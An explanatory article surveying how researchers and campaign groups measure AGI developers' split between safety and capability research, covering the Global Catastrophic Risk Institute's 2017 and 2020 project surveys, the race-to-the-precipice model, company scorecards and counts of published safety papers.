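# Surveys of how AGI developers weigh safety against capability research

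## What is being compared, and how outsiders can see it

Organisations that build artificial general intelligence divide their effort between making AI systems more capable and making them safe. Since 2017, researchers and campaign groups have tried to work out from the outside how each organisation divides its effort. The organisations often do not report their budgets or computing power, so most surveys rely on public sources such as company statements, research papers and safety policies.

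Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, unlike AI built for one task. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), the first survey of this kind, used a very similar definition. To illustrate the difference, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) cites Deep Blue, a computer that could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but at almost nothing else. An AI system can, however, be general without being very sophisticated. Both surveys looked for every project that was trying to build AGI or might contribute to it. More recent surveys mostly rate a handful of leading AI companies.

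Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work meant to keep them from causing serious harm, whether through people's misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. An organisation's safety share is the part of its papers, staff, computing power or money that goes to safety. Measuring this share from outside requires telling the two kinds of work apart, but one piece of work often belongs to both.

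### An example: training on human feedback

The standard example is a training method that OpenAI applied to GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked answers that the model produced. The team trained a second model on the rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward in further training of the first model.

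The retrained model was safer in several respects. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, although it did no better on tests for bias. It was also much more useful. The contractors preferred answers from a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

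OpenAI's alignment team, whose job was to make models do what people intend, ran the project, so a survey that sorts work by team or stated purpose would count it as safety. Sorting by effect gives a less certain answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that similar training made small models do worse on many tests but larger ones do better on some, and that it improved the programming ability of models already trained on code.

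People who count work on human feedback as safety research can argue that researchers must fix the basic failures of AI systems before they can study the harder ones, and that more ambitious safety methods reuse the same components. The opposing argument is that human feedback turned an awkward research tool into something people would pay for, which drew money into building more capable systems. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without human feedback. If companies would soon have found another way to make their models pleasant to use, it sped up capability research very little.

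Some researchers have tried to settle such cases by comparing the work's effects on safety and capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asks whether a piece of work improves safety more than it improves general capability, but warns against treating the two as opponents. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, and would limit the term "safety research" to goals that are measurably separable from general capability. The title refers to misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. By this standard, much of the work on human preferences would not count as safety research.

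The rule for classifying work as safety research can affect the comparison more than any difference between companies. If a company has 100 researchers, of whom 10 study dangerous behaviour in models and 20 work on human feedback, its safety share of staff is 10% or 30%, depending on whether human feedback counts as safety.

### Five kinds of evidence

Statements are the easiest evidence to collect. Almost every organisation says something about its aims on a website or in an interview, so a survey that relies on statements can include small and obscure projects. But statements show only the position an organisation wants to take in public. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that most of the corporate projects they found did not name profit as a goal, though profit may well have been one. Similarly, a project that never mentions safety may be ignoring it, or may simply not write about it.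 The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, was harsher. According to the index, reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

Published papers are firmer evidence, because a paper proves that somebody did the work and anyone can read, judge and count it. But companies choose what to publish. If a company stops publishing capability research for commercial reasons, the safety share of its papers rises even though no researchers have changed jobs. Keeping safety work internal lowers that share. A count also gives minor and major papers the same weight unless the counter corrects for it, and it needs a rule for what a safety paper is, which reopens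 the dispute over whether work on human feedback qualifies.

Dividing effort between safety and capability research is largely a matter of dividing staff, computing power and money, so figures on these resources are the most direct evidence. They are also the hardest to get. Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to know how capable each project was of building AGI, but funding and computing power often went unreported, so they used the size of the project instead, which they warned might be a misleading proxy. Even accurate figures can differ, since a company could assign a tenth of its researchers to safety but give them a hundredth of its computing power, and neither share would guarantee results.

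Documented practices are the procedures a company has put in writing. The most prominent is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Documented practices also include reports on tests of new models and rules that protect whistleblowers. Raters can use these documents to check specific points, such as whether outsiders examine a model before release. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 such points, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades are based largely on public material, along with a questionnaire that five of the nine companies completed.

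Documents are limited evidence of a company's priorities because a company can write them without changing much else. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Companies can also rewrite their documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Good practices may also result more from the law than from a company's own choices. The index attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies with no published framework, largely to Chinese regulation.

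Outcomes include how models behave, what accidents occur, and whether a company holds back a model it judges unsafe. They matter most, but they can be misleading evidence of how much effort a company puts into safety. Serious harm is rare, so a clean record may be luck. A company that looks hard for failures and reports them will have a worse record than one that does neither. Ren and colleagues also observe that a more capable system is less likely to cause random accidents but could do more damage if used maliciously. A falling accident rate may therefore reflect more capable models rather than more safety work.

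Two terms from measurement theory help separate these problems. Reliability is whether different raters, or repeated ratings, give the same result. Validity is whether a rating measures what its makers claim it measures. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) draws the same distinction for tests of AI systems. A reliable rating may not be valid. For example, ten people who count the pages of a company's safety framework will agree on the number, but it is almost useless for estimating how many researchers work on safety.

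*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. The two kinds of error also need different remedies. A larger panel helps when raters misjudge companies at random, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. But if every rater relies on the same flattering documents, adding raters only repeats the mistake and makes the result look more certain.

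Surveys of AGI developers face problems of both reliability and validity. Fitzgerald and two colleagues sorted written evidence into fixed categories, which social scientists call coding. They concede that other researchers might read the same evidence differently, and they changed a few of the codes from 2017 themselves. Raters can reduce this reliability problem by publishing their reasons, as these three did. Validity is harder to fix. One of the checks in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) is whether an evaluation covers the whole of its subject or "only an easily measurable subset". Published documents are easy to measure, but the balance between safety and capability work mostly is not, so a survey of that balance can end up measuring only the documents.

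### Why anyone asks: the race model

Outsiders would care less about how each organisation divides its effort between safety and capability research if they could trust it to do so sensibly. The main reason for doubt is competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this argument as a small mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from no precautions to complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as hoped. If the system fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

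A team that trims its precautions slightly raises both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster if it wins. Its rivals can make the same calculation. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, and that point may be far below full safety.

The shortfall depends partly on the number of teams. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, that capability and precautions count about equally in the race, and that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formula then gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. The risk is higher with five because a team's own recklessness can hurt it only if it wins, and it will probably lose anyway.

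The danger also depends on how much each team wants its own system to win. If the five teams mind a rival's success half as much, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%, because each team has less to gain by overtaking the others.

Once the teams know one another's capabilities, a narrow lead means a low level of safety. The leader can take time for precautions and still finish first only if it is far enough ahead of its nearest rival.

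The pattern has exceptions. Adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race was safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

The model is a quantitative argument, and its central assumption, that precautions always slow development, is open to question. Training on human feedback is at least a partial counterexample, because the same work made an AI model safer and a better product. The argument fits best where precautions bring no commercial benefit, such as months of extra testing before a release.

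Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers who chose in each round between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though this effect was weaker and statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. These findings fit the idea that rivals push one another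 to take more risks, but they were not among the registered predictions, and the players were volunteers in a game who put only themselves at risk.

The worry has nevertheless persisted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to the United States and China and predicts that a race between them will pull time and resources away from safety research. The worry has also shaped the surveys. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite the race model as a reason to record the number, goals and size of AGI projects.

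Later scorecards grade or score each organisation on a fixed list of criteria, focusing on what companies do about safety. A single researcher produced AI Lab Watch and weighted its criteria by importance. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks. Other researchers have counted safety papers, estimated the shares of staff, computing power and money that go to safety, or scored companies on disclosure and on keeping their promises. The table lists the surveys that rate or classify whole organisations on safety.

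| Survey | Years | Who is rated | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, first survey (Baum) | 2017 | 45 AGI projects | Statements and other published information |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, second survey (Fitzgerald and colleagues) | 2020 | 72 AGI projects | Statements and other published information |
| AI Lab Watch | From 2024 | Leading AI companies | Documented practices |
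| SaferAI ratings | From 2024 | Leading AI companies | Documented practices, chiefly safety frameworks |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | 2024, 2025 (twice), 2026 | Six companies at first, nine in 2026 | Documented practices, with statements, papers, test results and a company questionnaire |

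## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation as a whole, produced the first two surveys of AGI projects. Its executive director, Seth Baum, wrote the 2017 survey and explained in the institute's newsletter that earlier work on the risks of AGI was "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs" among the people trying to build it. He and two colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider search.

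Both surveys cover dozens of organisations, many of them tiny, and record safety as one of seven attributes of each. This makes them useful for estimating how many AGI projects did any safety work, but much less useful for estimating how much each project did.

### How the authors found projects

For the first survey, Baum read 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues kept these methods and added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a website where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

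Most of the increase came from better searching. Of the 72 projects, 39 were new to the survey, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found 26 of those through Crunchbase, GitHub or a reader. They also established that 24 of the 39 had already been running in 2017. Including these 24 and one other project that had since stopped raises the 2017 total from 45 to 70. On this count, the field grew by two projects in three years.

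The 2020 survey gives even its count of 72 projects as a lower bound, partly because the search was only in English and some projects start work before they have a public presence. Six of the projects running in 2017 were not publicly visible at the time, and the survey's guess is that a similar number were not visible in 2020.

A project counted as current if it had a visible update within the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The update did not have to show progress, since the research might be going on in private. A closed project still counted if it had been running at any time between 2018 and 2020, so the list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber shut down during the COVID-19 pandemic. Confusingly, the survey uses "active" both for current projects and for its highest safety category.

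The surveys put 39 other projects, mostly small companies, on a separate list instead of counting them as AGI projects, because they advertised a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Some may have used the term to attract attention. The surveys found no AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba. They also left out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, because these groups work on safety without building AGI. The surveys therefore show how many AGI projects did some safety research, but don't estimate how much safety research existed overall.

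### Why most deep-learning groups are missing

Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and related techniques, unless a group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI.

Their reasons were mainly practical. By 2020 there were too many such groups to examine one by one. Including them all would also have obscured the other projects and produced the unremarkable finding that many people work on deep learning. Researchers also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI or whether other kinds of algorithms would be needed.

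DeepMind and OpenAI qualified because both said they were trying to build AGI. Google Brain, another AI group at Google, did not qualify. It had done some AGI work with DeepMind, but the authors judged that it focused on narrow AI. So whether a deep-learning group's attitude to safety was examined could depend on how the group described its aims.

The authors acknowledged that the field would look "substantially different" if AGI could come from deep learning. This is a more serious limitation in hindsight, since the most capable AI systems of the following years used deep learning. Many of the 72 projects took other routes, such as simulating brains or writing programs modelled on theories of human thought.

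### The seven attributes and the four safety categories

For each project, the authors recorded the type of institution, whether it published its source code, any military connections, the countries it worked in, its stated goals for AGI, its engagement with AGI safety and its size. The safety attribute has four categories:

- Active: the project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety issues.
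- Moderate: the project acknowledges AGI safety issues but lacks dedicated efforts to address them.
- Dismissive: the project argues that AGI safety concerns are incorrect or misguided.
- Unspecified: the available sources were insufficient for a judgement.

Each project gets exactly one category. A project that has dedicated safety efforts but also argues that safety concerns are misguided is active. A project that acknowledges some safety issues and rejects others, without any dedicated effort, is moderate. The authors reasoned that a project might take some dangers seriously while rejecting the ones that other people had raised. "Dismissive" therefore covers only projects that reject safety concerns without acknowledging any, so the number of dismissive projects understates how many had argued against such concerns.

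Susaro, Richard Loosemore's AI company, illustrates how the classification rules work. The researchers classed it as a private corporation, with the United States as its main country and the United Kingdom as a partner. They recorded no open-source code because its GitHub page was empty of code, and they could not determine whether it had military connections. They interpreted the website's phrase about advancing "human and planetary welfare" as two goals, benefiting humanity and benefiting natural ecosystems. They judged the project small, the category for projects with about five full-time staff or fewer.

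The survey used two pieces of evidence to classify Susaro's stance on safety. Susaro promised on its website that its systems would have "an unprecedented degree of safety built into them", but Loosemore had argued in a 2014 paper that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was incoherent and could be "dismissed as extremely implausible". The paper alone would have suggested a classification of "dismissive", but the survey counted the website as evidence of dedicated efforts and classified the project as "active".

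The order of priority is clear enough, but the evidence is weak. Susaro's website described systems the company planned to build, and the survey's entry cites no safety research, staff or tests.

### Would another rater agree?

The authors' published evidence is inconsistent in places, as a comparison of Susaro with Monad, another small company, shows. Monad's founder had dismissed AGI safety as something nobody needs to think about if AGI is created properly. The authors inferred that creating AGI properly must include making it safe, so they rated Monad "moderate". Elsewhere in the survey, they describe Monad and Susaro together as projects that acknowledged possible risks but dismissed them as implausible if AGI is built correctly.

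Slogans caused a similar problem. Cognitive Science & Solutions described its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable, and the authors rated the company active. Mauhn, a Belgian company, said it focused on ethics and safety, and they rated it moderate. The first slogan does not seem to be better evidence of a dedicated effort than the second.

The authors also treated membership of the Partnership on AI differently from project to project. They rated CommAI, a Facebook project, moderate because Facebook was a founding partner of the Partnership, which had expressed concern about AI safety. They also cited Microsoft's membership when they rated Maluuba, a Microsoft company that had closed by 2020, moderate. Yet they listed Microsoft Research AI, a much larger project, as unspecified, which none of the four rules explains.

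Leabra, a university project that models the brain, has two different ratings in the same document. The introduction to the appendix uses it as an example of a corrected mistake, on the grounds that the 2017 survey should have rated it moderate, but Leabra's own entry rates it active.

These cases suggest that the distinction between moderate and active is less reliable than the other distinctions. They do not show how often two raters would disagree, and the survey reports no rate of agreement between independent coders. Two heads of surveyed projects, Ben Goertzel of OpenCog and SingularityNET and Marek Rosa of GoodAI, also commented on drafts. Their comments could have corrected mistakes but also introduced bias, though SingularityNET was still coded as unspecified.

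### What changed between 2017 and 2020

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues rated 18 projects active, 12 moderate and 4 dismissive. Subtraction leaves 38 unspecified.

Active projects were therefore 25% of the 72, but 53% of the 34 whose engagement with safety could be classified. If those 34 ratings are right, the true share of projects with a dedicated safety effort is between 25%, if none of the 38 unspecified projects had one, and 78%, if all of them did. It would be 53% only if such efforts were as common among the unspecified projects as among the rest. They are probably less common, because a project with a safety effort has more to write about.

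There are two sets of figures for 2017, both following the 2020 rules. One covers the 45 projects that Baum originally found, and the other covers all 70 identified by 2020.

| Projects | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first found | 45 | 13 (29%) | 4 (9%) | 2 (4%) | 26 (58%) |
| 2017, with later finds | 70 | 16 (23%) | 11 (16%) | 4 (6%) | 39 (56%) |
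| 2020 | 72 | 18 (25%) | 12 (17%) | 4 (6%) | 38 (53%) |

The two rows for 2017 differ because a wider search found 25 more projects. Only 3 of these were active on safety, while 7 were moderate, 2 were dismissive and 13 were unspecified. The original 45 had given too favourable an impression because the projects that were easiest to find were also more likely to have a visible safety effort.

Comparing the 70 projects of 2017 with the 72 of 2020 is the better way to measure real change, and it shows that the active share rose only slightly, from 23% to 25%. The share would seem to have fallen, from 29% to 25%, if the 72 were compared with the original 45 projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues pointed out that active and moderate projects together made up a greater share in 2020 than in the first survey (42% against 38%), but the whole increase came from moderate projects.

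The safety codes of individual projects also suggest little change. Of the 33 projects in both surveys, four have a new code. According to the 2020 survey, two of these differences reflect changes in the projects and two reflect mistakes in the 2017 survey. Leabra was one of the mistakes, and NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, was probably the other, because the evidence for its new code dates from 2016. That leaves Vicarious, which moved from moderate to active, and Cyc, which moved from unspecified to active.

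Vicarious discussed safety at length on its website. The evidence for Cyc is weaker, because it describes a feature that may be useful for safety but is also an ordinary selling point. A partner company trying to sell Cyc's technology said its software gave logical justifications that experts could review, which led to greater trust.

### Companies, universities and nonprofits

In 2017, Baum reported that corporate projects were more likely to be active on safety than academic ones. The 2020 survey reached a similar conclusion and reported that academic projects in particular had done relatively little. Its figures by institution group active and moderate projects together as "engaged" on safety. The table uses the survey's appendix to count active and moderate projects separately, and includes only projects based in one type of institution.

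| Institution | Projects | Active | Moderate | Engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate only | 42 | 9 | 10 | 19 (45%) |
| Academic only | 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 (38%) |
| Nonprofit only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 (75%) |

The gap between companies and universities is so small that one more engaged academic project would have closed it. Counting only active projects reverses the order, with 31% of academic projects active compared with 21% of corporate ones. That result is also fragile, because the academic figure would drop to 23% if Leabra were classed as moderate, as it is in the introduction to the appendix. All four dismissive projects were corporate.

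The authors cited the apparent weakness of academic projects to argue for university review boards that would examine risky AI research before it began. Such boards may be a good idea for other reasons, but the 2020 figures are little evidence that universities were worse than companies. The high figure for nonprofits is no more reliable, because it is based on four projects.

Stated goals show a clearer pattern. Among projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 of 20 were engaged on safety. Among those whose only stated goal was intellectual, such as understanding the mind, 4 of 11 were. People who want to help humanity may take more care, but part of the pattern may also reflect what projects chose to write about. Both attributes come from the same websites and papers, and a website that discusses how AGI will affect society is more likely to mention safety than one that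 discusses only theories of memory.

### Does silence mean neglect?

Fitzgerald and colleagues classified more than half of the projects as unspecified on safety. They thought the data were "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety", but warned that relying on public sources might overstate the neglect, because some projects might work on safety without publishing anything about it.

The corrections to the 2017 survey show that a project can appear silent on safety because a surveyor missed public evidence. Leabra had been listed as unspecified because Baum missed a 2017 paper containing ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. For NNAISENSE, he missed a proposal by one of its founders for research on AGI safety. Such corrections can add only published work, so they don't indicate how much work was going on in private.

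Some of the 38 unspecified projects had made statements relevant to safety. The leader of Sigma, a project at the University of Southern California, had questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible, but added that he had no particular expertise on the matter. Mind Simulation, a Russian company, had listed friendliness among its main principles. The Human Brain Project, a European research consortium, had published a report that discussed restrictions on the military use of openly published science. Preventing misuse is a safety aim, but the survey did not count the report as engagement with AGI safety.

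The appendix lists the attitude to safety of 19 of the 30 small projects (63%) as unspecified, compared with 19 of the 42 larger ones (45%). The smallest projects seem to have been one person's hobby. If someone has published only a page of code and a few paragraphs of explanation, the lack of a safety statement is weak evidence about their views. It is also unclear what safety work to expect from a hobbyist who has little prospect of building AGI.

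The authors took missing information about safety as a sign of neglect, but they interpreted missing information on other attributes differently. Only 3 of the 45 projects at companies stated a profit goal, but the authors did not assume that the others lacked one. They could not determine whether 61 projects had military connections, and they thought that many of these probably had none.

These readings can all be reasonable, because projects have different reasons to discuss each subject. A company that wants to look public-spirited has a reason to mention safety work and a reason not to mention profit. Its silence about safety is therefore better evidence that it does no safety work than its silence about profit is that it has no profit goal. This argument is weaker for university projects, which often described their work as research on human thought and may never have seen a need to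 address AGI safety.

If the 18 active ratings are correct, the authors' conclusion would be overturned only if they had missed more than half of the dedicated safety efforts at AGI projects. Had they found public evidence of exactly half, 36 projects would have had such an effort, which is half of the total and still not most. They could have missed more, but that is a lot to assume, particularly since some of the 18 ratings look generous.

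The survey is reasonable evidence that most AGI projects in 2020 were doing no dedicated safety work, but poor evidence about any particular project in the unspecified group. It proposes interviewing people in the projects to learn more.

### One category for very different efforts

Even a correct rating of "active" does not indicate how large a project's safety effort was. GoodAI, a Czech company, and Leabra both received this rating. GoodAI reported a dedicated safety team with a named leader, while the evidence for Leabra was a single paper that offered "some initial ideas".

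The size attribute doesn't show safety's share of a project's staff either, because it describes all of the project's AGI work. If two projects each had 100 staff, with 50 people working on safety at the first and one at the second, both would count as active on safety and large in size. The second project could have started with 50 safety researchers and dismissed 49 of them without losing its active rating. The surveys also contain no figures for safety's share of papers, computing power or money.

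DeepMind's rating also depends on what counts as safety work. The survey rated it active on safety because it collaborated with OpenAI on long-term safety, and cited an OpenAI blog post about learning from human preferences. This was an early form of training on human feedback, and a reader who regards that mainly as capability research would need other evidence that DeepMind was active on safety.

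OpenAI's rating rests partly on that collaboration and partly on its stated mission, which was to build safe and beneficial AGI. That mission doesn't show how OpenAI divides its effort between safety and capability research, since nearly all its work on AGI could count as pursuing it.

### The largest projects

The four largest projects in 2020 each had around 50 full-time staff or more, and the very largest had over 100. Two of them, DeepMind and OpenAI, were active on safety. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic projects based in Lausanne, Switzerland, and their engagement with safety was unspecified.

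DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and OpenAI are among the leading companies whose safety practices the Future of Life Institute grades. The European Commission began funding the Human Brain Project in 2013, and the funding was to last ten years. Blue Brain, which set out to build a detailed digital reconstruction of a mouse's brain, is not in the later scorecards because they cover only companies.

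*China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a narrower inventory, limited to one country. It includes a "seed list" of advanced AI research in China, covers brain-inspired AI and whole brain emulation as well as mainstream approaches, and discusses how to monitor this research for safety and security.

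## Counts of published safety research

The surveys of 2017 and 2020 gave the same rating to a project with one safety paper as to a project with a safety team. Counting papers is one way to distinguish such projects. Calculating the percentage of an organisation's papers that are about safety also adjusts for large organisations publishing more of everything. Researchers have calculated this percentage for particular companies, groups of universities and AI research as a whole. Their results range from about 2% to 15%, largely because they counted different things.

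### What the leading companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites by hand and searched a large preprint archive for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They included a paper if it was technical research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents.

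The count covered 80 papers, each assigned to one subfield. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 (39%). Another 19 (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Ten were on robustness to unusual inputs, nine were on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other 11 were spread across five smaller subfields. None covered the safety of interactions between AI systems, or how to control a model that may be working against its developer.

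Work on human feedback is the largest subfield, and its status as safety research is the most disputed. Without that work, the total falls from 80 to 49.

Delaney and colleagues did not count the companies' other papers, so their figures do not show what share of the companies' papers was about safety. The original summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where they worked, gave a total of 61 safety papers, but they later discovered that errors in their code had excluded some.

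Even the corrected list had gaps. In the comments on *IAPS*, a forum post by Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the list missed about half of his company's interpretability research from the period. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers lacked the right words in their titles and were not linked on the company's website. The count also depended partly on what each company called a paper. Delaney had included Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website called them papers, although Conmy thought some DeepMind blog posts were of a comparable standard.

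Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted both safety papers and other papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers, so the researchers added material from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not do the same for Meta and warned that they had probably undercounted its work.

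Their definition of safety research was broader than Delaney's. It covered any technical or policy research that identified or reduced harms from AI or made models more reliable, whether before or after release, so it included work on bias and privacy. They found 1,178 such papers, 383 by companies and 795 by universities.

Strauss and colleagues list 2,157 company papers under "All Generative AI", but this figure must exclude safety papers, because otherwise the company and university counts would not add up to 9,439. The companies therefore published 383 + 2,157 = 2,540 papers, of which 383, or 15.1%, were about safety. For universities, the share was 795 of 6,899, or 11.5%.

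The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing. Universities did far more of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of all the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with risks in the everyday use of AI, such as misinformation, persuasion or errors in medical settings.

### How the definition changes the share

To identify safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words that included "safety" and "alignment" but also "evaluation", "testing" and "control". About half of the 9,439 papers contained at least one of these words. They then had a language model check those papers, and it rejected most of them, leaving 1,178, or 12.5% of the total.

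Counting every paper that describes an evaluation as safety research would be a poor definition, since almost any paper about a new model describes one. But reasonable definitions can also give very different totals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics by keyword, classing 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as a mixture. Someone who regards discrimination by AI systems as a safety problem could count all 6,442, more than twice as many as someone who counts only the purely safety papers.

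The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET's analysts at Georgetown, deliberately chose a broad definition of AI safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes it as work focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition includes research on bias, robustness and explanations of AI decisions, but excludes most research on privacy and public policy.

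To apply the definition to millions of articles, CSET staff first labelled a sample by hand. ETO tried simple rules, such as keyword tests, on articles from the sample and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label many more articles, then trained a classifier on those articles. ETO warns that the classifier makes mistakes and that ETO's figures are estimates.

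On this basis, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Safety research roughly quadrupled over that period, but overall AI research also grew. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* also estimated 2%, for 2017 to 2022.

ETO's broad definition also affects which companies appear to publish the most safety research. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 include Microsoft (326), IBM (241) and the German engineering company Robert Bosch (93), but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

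Two counts from 2026 cover AI safety papers at major machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper that three leading conferences had accepted since 2019, based only on titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, took a similar approach to ten conferences and found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290, or 3.1%. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems as safety, but classed work on discrimination as ethics and work on the robustness of more ordinary systems as reliability.

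ETO's share is the smallest, even though its broad definition should give a larger share than a narrow one. This is probably because ETO compared safety research with all English-language articles on AI, whereas the others used only papers from selective conferences. ETO's data also ended in 2023, just before safety's share rose sharply at the three leading conferences.

| Count | Period | Safety papers | All papers | Safety share |
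|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues, three companies | Jan 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | Not counted | None |
| Strauss and colleagues, five companies | Jan 2020 to March 2025 | 383 | 2,540 on generative AI | 15.1% |
| Strauss and colleagues, six universities | Jan 2020 to March 2025 | 795 | 6,899 on generative AI | 11.5% |
| ETO, worldwide | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | All AI articles in English | About 2% |
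| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, three conferences | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |
| Silva, ten conferences | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 69,290 | 3.1% |

The definition of safety research can determine whether its share appears to be growing. At the three leading conferences, the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Silva found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) searched for keywords on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security. It reported a share of about 8% at four general conferences in 2025 and described that share as flat since 2019.

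Both trends can be real. Very few highly capable AI systems existed in 2019, so few papers could meet a definition of safety research that required one. Under Silva's rules, a 2020 paper on protecting an image classifier from manipulated pictures would probably count as reliability research, while a 2025 paper on protecting a chatbot from manipulated prompts would count as safety. Some of the growth in safety papers may therefore come from researchers applying familiar questions to new systems, rather than from people moving from capability research to safety research.

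### When companies stop publishing

Withholding capability papers can greatly raise the share of a company's published papers that are about safety. If a company writes 90 capability papers and 10 safety papers a year and publishes them all, its safety share is 10%. If it withholds 60 of the capability papers because rivals could profit from them, the share rises to 10 out of 40, or 25%.

There is some evidence of such withholding. Strauss and colleagues found that several organisations published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cited press reporting that DeepMind might be holding back research for competitive reasons, and thought that its shift from pure research towards products had probably contributed too. Secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the universities also published less.

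Companies' withholding of research on other subjects could explain why they had a higher safety share than universities in the same data. The companies' true share would match the universities' 11.5% if they had published all of their safety papers but withheld about 780 others, a little over a quarter of their non-safety papers. That is plausible for companies with valuable secrets, so the gap of less than four percentage points is weak evidence that companies put a larger share of their effort into safety.

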